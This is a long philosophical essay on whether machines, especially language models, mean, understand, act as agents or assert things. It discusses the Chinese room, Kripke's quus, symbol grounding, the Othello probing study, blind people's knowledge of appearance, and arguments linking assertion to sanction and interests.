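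Hauser may be right about the word, but that credits Cal with very little. The more important disagreement is about "adds", which is harder to settle because people do two things at once when they add. When Ana adds 7 and 5, she follows a method that gives the right sum, and she also means numbers by her figures. The calculator clearly follows such a method. Dretske's argument gives a reason to doubt that it means numbers by its figures, but not that it has a general method. Someone who says "It doesn't add" should make clear which of the two they are denying.

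### The Chinese room, premise by premise

Searle's room, in which he answers Chinese questions by following an English instruction book, supports an argument that he later set out in steps:

1. Computer programs are *syntactic*: they specify operations on symbols by their form alone.
2. Minds have *semantics*: their thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.
4. Therefore running a program is not by itself enough for having a mind.

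Few people object to the second premise. Some philosophers dispute the first, because a running program is a physical process with causes and effects, not just a list of rules. But most of the dispute is about the third, which the Chinese room is supposed to establish by showing that Searle could have all the syntax he needs to answer the questions and still not know what they are about.

The conclusion contradicts what Searle (2002) calls *Strong AI*, the view that having a program is all there is to having a mind. It does not follow that no computer has a mind. Some mammals are dogs, even though being a mammal is not enough to make something a dog. Hauser (1997) objects in *Searle's Chinese Box* that the argument does not refute the claim that computers do or can think. The Chinese room argument also does not establish Searle's further view that understanding depends on the causal powers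 of the brain.

According to the *systems reply*, Searle is only one part of the room, and the whole system, including the book and the boxes of symbols, understands Chinese, just as Ana understands English although no single nerve cell in her brain does. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and do all the work in his head, and that he still wouldn't understand Chinese even though the whole system would then be inside him.

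This answer assumes that anything inside Searle that understood Chinese would make *him* understand it. But what is true of one system may be false of another that runs on it. When one computer runs a program that imitates a second, for example, the imitated machine can crash while its host works normally. The man who had memorised the book would answer "no" if asked in English whether he understood Chinese, and "yes" if asked in Chinese. The Chinese answer may not be true, but Searle cannot refute it by reporting that he himself understands no Chinese.

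According to the *robot reply*, the room lacks contact with the world. If engineers put the computer inside a robot with cameras and arms, its symbols for "hamburger" would be connected with hamburgers. Searle responded that people who give this reply have already admitted that handling symbols is not enough, since they want to add cameras and arms. He also argued that if he sat in the robot's head, the camera's signals would reach him as more symbols that he didn't understand.

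Searle was right that the robot reply gives up Strong AI, but someone can believe that some machine understands something without defending Strong AI. His second point again considers only what the man in the room knows. No nerve cell in Ana's visual system knows that its signals came from a hamburger, yet she can see the hamburger. Searle accepted that brains understand even though their parts do not, because he credited brains with special causal powers. He did not say how those powers produce meaning, so his argument gives no way to check whether a machine has equivalent powers.

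### Original and derived intentionality

In philosophy, *intentionality* is the property of being about something, which thoughts, sentences and maps all have. A state has *derived intentionality* if it means something only because someone interprets it or designed it to mean that, and *original intentionality* if it means something in its own right. The ink in an encyclopedia is about Panama only because people write and read it that way, whereas a person's thought about Panama seems to be about Panama without anyone interpreting it. Searle and Dretske hold that any intentionality a machine has is derived.

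The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that human meaning is derived too. He described a coin detector in an American drinks machine and called the detector a *two-bitser*, after an old name for a quarter. A quarter puts the detector in a certain state, and it accepts the coin. If a worthless metal disc puts the detector in the same state, that is an error.

Suppose someone ships the device to Panama, where the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, size and composition as American quarters. If a Panamanian drinks company has chosen the device to detect quarter-balboas, accepting one is correct and accepting an American quarter is a mistake, the reverse of what was true in the United States. Nothing inside the device has changed. The meaning of its state depends on what people have selected the device to do, so even an exhaustive examination of the device would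 not reveal that meaning.

Dennett's opponents accept all this about coin detectors but not about people. Suppose another planet has animals that look just like horses but belong to a different species, and someone secretly takes a man called Jones there and shows him one. Dennett's opponents think there must be a fact about whether Jones mistakenly believes he sees a horse or correctly believes he sees one of the other animals. Dennett thought people were just more sophisticated coin detectors, so there need be no deeper fact about which belief Jones has.

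Dennett supported this with a story about a robot. You want to live to see the year 2401, so you have yourself frozen in a capsule and build a robot to protect it. You will be unconscious for some 400 years, so the robot must find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans. Its purposes all derive from yours. Dennett then compared the robot to humans, whose bodies and brains were built by natural selection because they helped to preserve and copy genes. If the robot's meanings are merely derived because it exists to serve you, ours are derived as well.

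One weakness of the comparison is that the robot's builder has intentions the robot could inherit, whereas natural selection has none. So by the definition above, meaning that comes from natural selection is not derived. But if a blind process of selection can produce original meaning in people, a denier still needs to explain why no process that shapes a machine could do the same. Pointing out that somebody built the machine is not enough, since people could also build one by letting many designs compete and keeping the ones that worked.

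### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke raised a more radical doubt in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that Ana has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she says 125. Kripke imagined a sceptic who suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, *quus*:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

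*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

If she meant quus rather than plus, she should have said 5. Every sum she had done before fits quus as well as plus. The sceptic asks what fact about her shows that she did not mean quus, though the sceptic does not really think she did.

Ana might say that she learnt a rule, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together. But the sceptic can ask how she knows that by "count" she meant counting, and not something that agrees with counting only for small heaps. She might say instead that she would have answered 125 if asked. However, people also tend to make certain mistakes, so what she would say is not always what she should say. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no tendency to give any answer to sums that include them. A special feeling that goes with the word "plus" would not help either,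 because no feeling contains the answers to infinitely many sums.

Looking inside her head seems more promising. To compute quus, Levesque's Book B, the pamphlet of instructions for adding column by column, would need an extra step to check whether either number was 57 or more. A quus machine is therefore physically different from an ordinary adding machine. Real machines can behave in quus-like ways. Nanda's small network, which adds as if on a clock with 113 hours, agrees with ordinary addition until the sum reaches 113, and it gives 12 for 68 + 57. Researchers know the network is doing clock addition and not making a mistake, because they know what they trained it to do and have worked out its method.

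Kripke's answer was that real machines are finite and sometimes break. To say that a machine that outputs 5 has broken down, rather than computed quus correctly, we have to know what it was supposed to do. We can ask a calculator's designer, but Ana has no designer, so she is worse off than the calculator on this point.

This is a serious problem for anyone who says that no physical fact makes a calculator's symbols mean numbers, because they must also explain what makes Ana's symbols mean numbers.

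In *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992), the philosopher James Ross argued that some human thinking is completely determinate, since a person who adds is really adding and not doing something that has merely agreed with addition so far. He claimed that no physical process is determinate in this way, and concluded that such thinking is not wholly physical and that calculators only imitate adding. His argument is valid, and unlike most denials, it gives a reason to judge humans and machines differently.

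But Kripke's sceptic had challenged exactly the claim that Ross starts from. Ross replied that denying it is self-defeating, because if nobody ever really reasons in a valid form, the denier's own argument isn't valid either. This reply demands too much, since to argue well people need only follow steps that lead from truths to truths in the cases they meet, without having settled every possible case in advance. It is also unclear how being non-physical would help. Kripke considered the suggestion that meaning "plus" is a unique kind of mental state, and thought it left that state completely mysterious.

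Other philosophers ask for less determinacy. Ruth Millikan proposed that biological purposes can settle which rule a creature follows, just as a heart's purpose is to pump blood even if it sometimes fails. Kripke himself suggested that we are entitled to say someone means plus if their answers agree often enough with those of their community. Dennett would accept that meaning is never perfectly determinate. Anyone who takes one of these views can say that Ana adds, but they can no longer deny that the calculator adds just because its physical states fit more than one interpretation. They would need another reason, such as that the calculator has no history of learning or doesn't belong to a community.

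### The octopus and the bear

A language model handles words as well as numerals, and many words stand for things people can see and touch. Harnad (1990) called the problem of connecting symbols to such things the *symbol grounding problem*. He compared a system without these connections to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more unfamiliar symbols.

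Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) applied this worry to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They imagined two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies very well, and one day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. A notices nothing as long as they exchange small talk. Then an angry bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

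Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between expressions and *communicative intents*, the things speakers want to convey, which usually concern the world outside language. They concluded that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning.

The story contains a prediction and a claim about what meaning is. The prediction has not held up. GPT-2, a 2019 model, gave unhelpful replies when Bender and Koller tried the bear message on it, but present chatbots can offer sensible advice about bears. The octopus had only one couple's conversation to learn from, while a language model has learnt from millions of people, including many who have written about bears. Better replies don't refute the claim about meaning, because Bender and Koller can say that good advice about bears is still only form.

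They also allowed that a system might learn some meaning if its training data included something besides form, such as pictures that go with the words. Many current models are trained on images as well, and on people's judgements of which answers are true or helpful. The argument was not meant to cover these models without changes.

The objection that a model has no contact with the things its words describe is also harder to sustain if people are held to the same standard. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975) admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms because others in his community could tell the trees apart. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have suggested that a language model's words might refer in the same way, through the history of the words it has learnt. A critic could fairly answer that Putnam intended to use "elm" as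 other speakers do, and that a model has no such intention. But the critic is then objecting to the model's lack of intentions, not to its lack of contact with trees.

### Whether text can connect words to the world

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière separate several things that people mean by "grounding". One is a connection with the senses and movement. Another, *referential* grounding, is what makes an internal state refer to something in the world, so that the state can be right or wrong about that thing. They think the vector grounding problem concerns reference, and that a system can have referential grounding without senses.

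For an internal state to refer to something in the world, Mollo and Millière require it to carry information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire. The state must also have acquired the function of carrying that information, through a process that kept the state because it carried it. This resembles Dennett's treatment of the coin detector. Suppose that developers reward a model for true statements about tides. Training then strengthens internal states that track facts about tides, and does so because they track those facts. The model has never seen the sea, but people who know about the sea have helped to judge its answers. Mollo and Millière argue that such training can make some of a model's states refer to things in the world. They also think that adding a camera would not guarantee reference, since the camera's signals need a function too.

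Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), reach a similar conclusion by a longer route. They compare language models with five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation. The internal states must:

- carry information about the world
- influence what the system does
- support sensible reasoning
- have a structure that mirrors what they represent
- have come about through some kind of selection.

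Goldstein and Levinstein think language models meet all five, though they leave open whether the models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

One of their main examples is a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". Nobody gave it the rules or any information about the board. It learnt to produce mostly legal moves, although there are far too many possible positions to memorise. The researchers then trained probes to read the state of each of the 64 squares (black, white or empty) from the model's internal activity, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

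As Millière and Buckner point out, a probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. Li and colleagues therefore changed the model's internal activity to match a different position, and the model then chose moves that were legal in the new position. This is strong evidence that the model used something like a board.

The Othello experiment refutes the general claim that training on strings of symbols can teach a system only about strings. It is weaker evidence that a system can learn about bears this way. Othello, like chess, consists of positions and moves, so text can contain everything that matters about it. A bear has weight, claws and a smell, which text can only describe. The experiment does not show how much a system can learn from text about the world beyond games.

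### What blind people know about appearance

Studies of people born blind give evidence about what someone can learn without sight. The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman (1985) studied a blind child, Kelli. When told to look up, she kept her head still and reached upwards with her hands, whereas blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads. Kelli had given "look" a meaning that suited her own way of exploring.

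Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) compared what 20 adults blind from birth knew about how animals look with what two groups of sighted adults (20 and 35 people) knew. Participants ranked animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted participants largely agreed about everything except colour.

The exception is surprising if blind people learn about appearance by remembering what sighted people say. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, as in "elephants are grey", but blind people differed from them most on colour. Kim and her colleagues concluded that blind people infer much of what they know about an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that bats are flying mammals can infer that bats have fur and are shaped like birds.

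Blind people also understand colour better than this result may suggest. Kim, Bedny and others (2021) later found that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more often than two cars. They also gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do, such as that a stop sign's colour helps people recognise it.

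This is good evidence against any requirement that a person must see colours to mean anything by colour words. It gives less support to the claim that a language model that has learnt only from text can mean anything by its words, because blind people can touch, hear and move, and they talk with other people about things they all encounter. As Rapaport said in reply to Hauser, even Helen Keller had causal connections with the world through touch.

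### Comparing concepts in people and models

Researchers can look for the effects of missing senses more directly by asking models and people the same questions about words. Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) compared models' and people's ratings of about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 participants and one with 3,500. Some ratings, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is, had little to do with the senses. Others measured how much people experience a thing through sight, smell or touch, or through movements of the hands or feet.

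The models' ratings were most similar to people's on questions that did not concern the senses, less similar on sensory questions, and least similar on questions about movement. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people on the visual questions. This last result matters most because it links the gap to a particular kind of missing experience. If text-only models were worse at rating words in general, there would be no reason to expect images to help with the visual questions in particular.

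Changde Du and colleagues (2025) instead showed models three objects at a time, as words or pictures, and asked which was least like the other two. From 4.7 million such judgements about 1,854 objects, they worked out 66 dimensions on which the models seemed to compare things. Many of these dimensions, such as whether something is an animal or food, made sense to people. Here too the models differed from people, relying less on how the objects looked and more on what kind of thing each object was.

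Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be closer to people. The studies also measured how closely models resemble typical people, which is not quite the same as whether they understand. Someone born without legs might give unusual answers about which words involve the feet, but nobody would say they don't understand "kick".

The evidence does show that some kinds of understanding require sensory contact. Recognition is the clearest case, since a person or machine that receives no light cannot pick out the red apple by looking. The comparisons by Xu and colleagues suggest that learning only from text also weakens a system's detailed knowledge of how people experience things with their bodies, though they do not show that such knowledge is impossible to gain from text. Knowing what red looks like may require having seen it, but that is a question about conscious experience.

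Evidence suggests that much other understanding does not depend on having seen the thing understood. Blind people can explain why stop signs are red, and people who have never seen the sea can explain how the Moon's gravity causes tides. A critic who says that the chatbot cannot understand the tides because it has never seen any must say which part of the explanation requires having seen them. The critic may mean that the chatbot could not tell from a beach whether the tide was coming in, which a camera might fix. But if the critic means that none of the chatbot's words are about anything, a camera is irrelevant, and the critic needs a theory of meaning that explains what Ana's words have that the chatbot's lack.

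## Denials of agency, and how one denial leads to another

A critic may accept that the chatbot's words are about the tides but still deny that it *told* anybody about them, because telling is an action and, on this view, a chatbot does nothing of its own. When asked why it cannot tell us things, the critic often says that it lacks another ability, and then explains that lack by the absence of a third. We need to know what the critic means by an "agent" to judge such a chain of denials, and philosophers and scientists define the term in at least three ways.

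### Learning to get results

The least demanding definition comes from machine learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, compares two programs. AlexNet, from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, an algorithm compared its answer for each picture with the correct label and adjusted the network. DQN, from 2015, learnt to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score, without labels for the correct moves. Each move also changed the screens it received next, whereas AlexNet's answers had no effect on which picture followed.

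DQN therefore had to learn that some moves are worth making only for what they lead to. It kept an estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), of the total reward it could expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each move, it corrected the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)

R is the reward it has just received, Q(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that opening a door earns nothing but leads to a coin worth 10 points, that γ is 0.9, and that all the estimates start at 0. The first time the program takes the coin, the formula gives 10 + 0 − 0 = 10. If the estimate for taking the coin rises all the way to 10, then the next time the program opens the door, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Opening the door now has a high estimate, although it has never earned a point.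 (Real programs usually correct their estimates by only a fraction each time.)

According to Butlin, an agent has learnt to respond to its situation through a process that takes into account the consequences of its responses. DQN is an agent in this sense, but AlexNet is not. A heart is not an agent either, because it has no goal, although it has a function that it can perform well or badly.

This account has some odd consequences. A program that receives a complete map of a maze and works out the best route is not an agent, because it has learnt nothing. Nor is a network trained to copy DQN's moves from examples, even if it plays identically, because its training rewarded it for matching the examples and not for what the moves achieved. Butlin similarly accepts that if an exact replica of an adult human formed by chance in a swamp, it would not be an agent at first, because it would have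 no history of learning. Many readers will find that hard to believe, but even those who accept it should admit that the copying network plays Atari games as well as DQN does, so it can lack agency in this sense without lacking the competence.

Butlin did not count base language models as agents, since a model's predictions in pretraining do not affect which text it sees next. Posttraining can change this, for example when developers reward a model for finding the error in a computer program, which takes many steps. Each step affects what the model sees next, and the reward comes at the end, so the model seems to meet Butlin's conditions. Training that rewards single replies is harder to classify because it depends on what counts as an output. If the whole reply is one output, the training resembles learning which of several slot machines pays best, which Butlin excludes because the choice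 does not change the situation. If each token is an output, the earlier ones affect what comes later.

### Making and maintaining oneself

Some biologists and philosophers want more than learning from results. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions:

- *Individuality*: the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A bacterium makes the membrane that encloses it, but people decide where a computer ends and its power supply begins.
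- *Asymmetry*: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings, as a flying bird is and a falling leaf is not.
- *Normativity*: the system regulates its activity according to some norm, so that it can go wrong. A bacterium that swims away from the sugar it needs is going wrong.

These conditions do not require much intelligence. Barandiaran and his colleagues thought that even a protocell, a chemical system simpler than any bacterium, could be an agent. But DQN fails the first condition, since nothing it does keeps it in existence, and its programmers chose the score it pursues. A bacterium probably fails Butlin's test, because its way of finding sugar evolved and was not learned. Neither definition is therefore a stricter version of the other, and a critic who says that a machine lacks "even minimal agency" should say which definition they mean.

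The three conditions rest on the idea that living things must actively maintain themselves. A cell, unlike a stone, falls apart unless it keeps taking in energy and rebuilding itself. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, argues that agency begins with this kind of self-maintenance and traces its development from protocells to human autonomy.

Johannes Jaeger and colleagues (2024) use the same idea against computers. In their view, the world does not present an organism with ready-made problems, so the organism must first work out what is relevant to it. It can do this because it has to keep working to stay alive, and so some things matter to it and others don't. An algorithm solves only problems that somebody has already defined. They conclude that agency and cognition are not forms of computation, so a better algorithm would not make a computer an agent.

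This argument explains how something could matter to a bacterium without assuming that the bacterium has a mind, and it gives a principled reason to treat organisms and computers differently. A parity argument cannot refute it, because every human is alive. Even a patient who depends on a ventilator, and who can still act, has cells that maintain themselves.

People often act against their own survival. A hunger striker, for example, has a goal other than staying alive. Barandiaran can reply that human norms grow out of simpler biological ones without always serving them. But if a norm can exist without serving survival, we need a reason to think it could not exist in something that was never alive.

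The claim about ready-made problems is also less clear than it looks. A person may give a chatbot a long, confused email and ask what to do about it, and the chatbot has to pick out what is relevant. A critic may say that the person still set the problem, but so does a client who brings a lawyer a box of papers. Being alive may explain why the lawyer cares about the result, but the quality of the advice depends on whether the lawyer finds the important papers.

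### Acting for reasons and answering for them

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. If Ana opens a window because the room is stuffy, she can give that as her reason. If she sneezes, she can say what caused it but not what she did it for.

Acting for a reason is different from being able to state that reason. Butlin (2023) argues that programs that learn how their environment works and use this to look ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. R-Max, a program from 2002, learns what each action leads to and then takes the first step of the most rewarding sequence it can find. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats a similar ability, modeling what would result from one's actions, as the essential property of "genuine" agency in nature or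 in machines. By that standard, R-Max seems to qualify but DQN does not, because DQN learns how valuable its moves are without learning what they lead to.

R-Max cannot explain why it did something. A chatbot can give an explanation, but it may be false, as Claude's was when it described carrying the 1. People also give false explanations. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings, tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, and said they chose it for its quality. So the third definition cannot require people to always be right about their reasons. It is more reasonable to require that a good objection can change what they do.

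Answering for an action can also mean taking the blame for it. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, counts an agent as morally responsible for an action if it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish the agent for it. Moral responsibility in this sense requires more than acting for reasons. A four-year-old who hides a biscuit has a reason and may be able to say what it is, but we do not blame the child as we would an adult. So showing that a machine cannot be to blame does not show that it did not act.

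The table applies the three definitions to some examples.

| | Has learnt to act for later results | Makes and maintains itself | Acts for reasons and can answer for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No |
| AlexNet | No | No | No |
| DQN | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium | No, its responses evolved | Yes | No |
| Chatbot rewarded for long tasks | Probably | No | Disputed |
| Toddler | Yes | Yes | In part |
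| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The chatbot's last entry depends partly on how consistently it behaves. Goldstein and Levinstein leave that question open because they find the evidence from how language models play games suggestive but not decisive.

### A chain that begins with assertion

Philosophers use *assertion* to mean stating that something is so, which takes more than saying a sentence. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives the example of someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" only to test a microphone. *AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two requirements: the speaker's output must have the function of describing how things are, and the people who deal with the speaker must be able to impose sanctions on the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn think that base language models fail the first requirement, and that models trained further to give correct answers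 may meet it but still fail the second.

Butlin and Viebahn include the second requirement because they see assertion as a social practice with rules. If Ana tells you that high tide is at noon and you find the beach dry, you will trust her less next time. In their view, this loss of credibility is a sanction only if people keep track of how credible she is, she is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for her.

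They accept that people keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and that training on human ratings may make it sensitive to this. It fails the third condition. The argument can be set out as a chain:

1. A chatbot can assert only if people can sanction it.
2. People can sanction it only if losing credibility can be bad for it.
3. Something can be bad for it only if it has interests.
4. It has interests only if it is conscious or cares about something.
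5. Present chatbots are not conscious and care about nothing.
6. Therefore present chatbots cannot assert.

Butlin and Viebahn are less sure of the fourth step than of the others. They say only that consciousness or caring would probably be necessary, and that there is little reason to think current chatbots have either.

A long chain can be weak even if every step is plausible. If each of the first five steps has a probability of 0.8, given the ones before it, the probability that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The conclusion that chatbots cannot assert could be more probable than that, since there may be other reasons to believe it, but this argument would do little to settle the question.

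The claim that assertion requires being open to sanction is meant as a claim about what assertion is. If it were only unusual to assert things without risking a sanction, it would not follow that chatbots never assert. Yet a rule can apply to somebody whom nobody can punish for breaking it. A diplomat who parks on a crossing may break the local law even if the police cannot prosecute. Perhaps the rules of assertion are different, because without any sanctions nobody would have reason to trust what people say. This would show that the practice needs sanctions in general, but not that every speaker must be open to them.

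Some people also lack part of what sanction requires. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting new memories. He could not have remembered the next day that people had stopped believing him, but he could still state facts in conversation. Butlin and Viebahn could fairly reply that he would notice doubt while the conversation lasted, but a chatbot may also respond to doubt within a conversation.

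*No sanction without harm.* Butlin and Viebahn defend this step with a thermometer that has a feedback button. People press the button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and it responds, but nobody would say it asserts anything. They conclude that the possibility of harm is missing.

But the thermometer lacks much besides interests. It cannot explain why it gave a reading, defend the reading against a challenge, or retract it when someone shows that it is unsupported. Williams and Bayne note that people expect all of this from someone who asserts something, and that advanced chatbots do it to an impressive degree, though far from perfectly. The example therefore shows that the first two conditions are not enough for assertion, but not that harm is the missing condition.

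Toddlers are the best human test of whether assertion requires a stake in one's own credibility. Asked what she did today, a two-year-old says "Zoo!" Williams and Bayne doubt that losing credibility is bad for young children in any robust sense, and in any case toddlers are not sensitive to their reputations as adults are. They can still learn from correction, as when a parent says that the animal in a picture is a rhinoceros and not a dinosaur. If the toddler has asserted that she went to the zoo, then assertion does not require such a stake. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that she has not quite asserted it yet.

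Williams and Bayne would place the toddler somewhere between asserting and not asserting. They compare her with a child who can take a few unsteady steps but cannot really walk. They call both toddlers and chatbots *proto-asserters*, meaning that they have only some of the features of an asserter, or have them only in part. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel disagree because they doubt that promising or asserting comes in degrees. The graded view seems right about children, since it is hard to believe that a child goes from no assertion to full assertion all at once. It does not follow that chatbots are developing in the same way, and Williams and Bayne do not say that they are.

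Whether the third step, "no harm without interests", is true depends on what "interests" means, though it sounds true by definition. If a thing's interests are only what is good for it, the step is true. Water is then in a tomato plant's interests, because drought is bad for it, and the plant is a counterexample to the fourth step unless plants are conscious or care. If having interests means minding what happens, the fourth step is nearly a definition, but the plant is a counterexample to the third, because drought harms it even though it doesn't mind. The chain works only if "interests" has the same meaning throughout.

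If "harm" has the second meaning throughout, the speaker must mind losing credibility. But a man who does not care what anyone thinks of him can still tell you the time. Losing credibility may be bad for him anyway, as it was for the boy who cried wolf, because nobody will come when he needs help. That is harm in the first sense, and a critic would need a further reason to connect that kind of harm with consciousness.

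The last step is a factual claim. In August 2025 Anthropic let its chatbot Claude end conversations that caused it what the company called "apparent distress". Lawfare describes this as the first product decision motivated by the chance that language models have interests. The precaution shows that a developer was unwilling to treat this step as certain, though it is not evidence that the models do have interests.

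### Who has spoken if the chatbot has not

If chatbots do not assert things, it may seem that someone else does so through them. The philosopher Philip Nickel compared this with a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The daughter makes the request, but her father is responsible for it.

Williams and Bayne object that in most conversations with a chatbot, nobody is in the father's place. Nobody at the company has decided to tell you that high tide is at noon, or has even seen the sentence. The comparison works better when an organisation uses a chatbot to speak for it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

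Such a ruling settles who has to pay. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that this still leaves a gap, because people who speak take on commitments to particular people. If Ana tells you when high tide is, you may ask her how she knows. If a chatbot gives you the wrong time and the company compensates you for a wet picnic, the payment doesn't make the company a participant in the conversation. Denying that chatbots make assertions can therefore leave someone who relied on a chatbot's statement with nobody to question about it.

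### How chains end

Butlin and Viebahn's chain of denials ends in a stated property, consciousness or caring. This is a strength because others can then question whether the property matters and whether machines lack it.

In 1979 the American philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". He thought that this lack of caring limits what they can understand. In a fable he discussed, a snake kills a farmer's son, and the farmer cuts off the snake's tail. When the farmer later proposes that they become friends, the snake refuses, because neither of them will ever forget what he has lost. Haugeland thought that readers grasp such a story because they too have things they could lose.

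If this is a prediction that a machine will miss the point of the fable, we can test it on new fables. If a machine explains them all well and Haugeland's defender still denies that it understands, the defender is claiming that understanding a story partly consists of caring. It is plausible that being moved by the snake's answer requires caring. It is less plausible that seeing why the snake refuses does, since somebody could work that out about a creature with very different concerns, and even less plausible that understanding the tides does.

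In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), the British neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on our nature as living organisms, so computers are unlikely to become conscious just by becoming more intelligent. Seth separates consciousness from intelligence, so anyone who uses his argument to deny that a machine can reason must also show that reasoning requires consciousness.

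A critic may also name consciousness without saying what it is. Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026) quotes the writer Ted Chiang, who argues that taking seriously the idea that language models are conscious is like supposing that a Word document containing a conversation holds several sleeping minds, which wake whenever somebody opens it. He adds that we can know some things are not conscious without fully understanding consciousness. He is right about that and about documents, but a transcript of a conversation with Ana is not conscious either. The dispute is about the process that produces the words, and the comparison with a document does not settle it.

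Other chains of denials are circular. Suppose a critic says that a chatbot cannot act because it has no goals of its own. Asked why the goals it pursues are not its own, the critic says that only an agent can have goals of its own. Both statements may be true, and terms that depend on each other can still be clear, as "buyer" and "seller" are. But the link between agency and goals doesn't show whether the chatbot has either, just as knowing that every buyer needs a seller doesn't show whether a sale has taken place. Someone who believed that the chatbot was an agent could use the same link to conclude that its goals were its own.

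Adrian de Wynter (2026) makes a related criticism of both sides in a paper whose abstract Language Log reprints. He built and trained a simple neural network inside the medieval warfare video game *Age of Empires II* to show that systems made of unlikely materials could in principle produce the same responses as a language model. He argues that researchers who start by assuming that a system has, or lacks, an attribute such as understanding will reach circular or uninformative conclusions. He wants them to first state how they will measure the attribute. This is good advice for experiments, but it would not satisfy Searle, who denies that any measurement of behaviour could settle the matter.

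A chain of denials may also end with another unexplained "genuine" or "real". A critic may say that a chatbot has goals but not genuine goals, because it has no real stake in the outcome, without saying what would make a stake real. This only moves the difficulty from "goals" to "stake", a less familiar word. *Agency as a functional kind* also uses the term "genuine agency", but it states what genuine agency requires, so a reader can check whether a given program has it.

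### Turning the argument round

Cappelen and Dever accept the critic's link in their reply. Suppose detectives have evidence that Smith shot Jones, and somebody objects that the killer must have had a gun and Smith does not own one. If the evidence against Smith is good, and the only reason to think he has no gun is that most people in the area don't own one, the detectives should conclude that he probably had a gun. But if the only evidence against him is that he owed Jones money, and a careful search of his house and the local gun shops' records has found nothing, they should start to doubt that he did it.

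Both sides accept "if A, then B", but the critic argues from *not B* to *not A*, while Cappelen and Dever argue from A to B. For example, they claim to observe that Claude answers questions. If a critic says that answering questions requires understanding, Cappelen and Dever conclude that Claude understands. Each requirement of this kind that a critic proposes therefore lets Cappelen and Dever attribute another mental state to Claude.

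The better direction depends on how strong the evidence was for each part. Let A be "the chatbot asserts things" and B be "the chatbot can be harmed". The table shows how two people's beliefs change when they become convinced that nothing can assert unless it can be harmed. The starting figures are invented, and each person at first treats the two questions as unrelated.

| | Probability of A, before | Probability of B, before | Probability of A, after | Probability of B, after |
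|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Second person | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

These figures come from ruling out the case in which the chatbot asserts but cannot be harmed, then rescaling the rest. For the first person, that case had a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Of the remaining 0.37, the case in which the chatbot asserts and can be harmed makes up 0.27, and 0.27 ÷ 0.37 is about 0.73. After accepting the same link, the first person thinks that the chatbot can probably be harmed, and the second thinks that it almost certainly does not assert anything.

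Both people could also doubt the link, and in this case they probably should. A correct answer about when high tide was would be strange evidence that a chatbot can be harmed. If it seems wrong to say that only something that can be harmed could tell us the time of high tide, then at least one of the steps that led to that claim is probably wrong too.

The reversal begs the question when its description of what we observe already includes what is in dispute, as when a detective starts from "Smith is the murderer" rather than from having seen Smith fire at Jones. Critics can agree that Claude observably produces text that correctly answers a question, in the sense that a reader who takes it as an answer will learn the truth. But a timetable also gives correct answers in that sense, and nobody thinks this requires understanding. Critics who say that answering requires understanding mean a richer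 kind of answering. The reversal therefore fails if it uses "answers" in the weaker sense to describe what we observe and in the richer sense to infer understanding.

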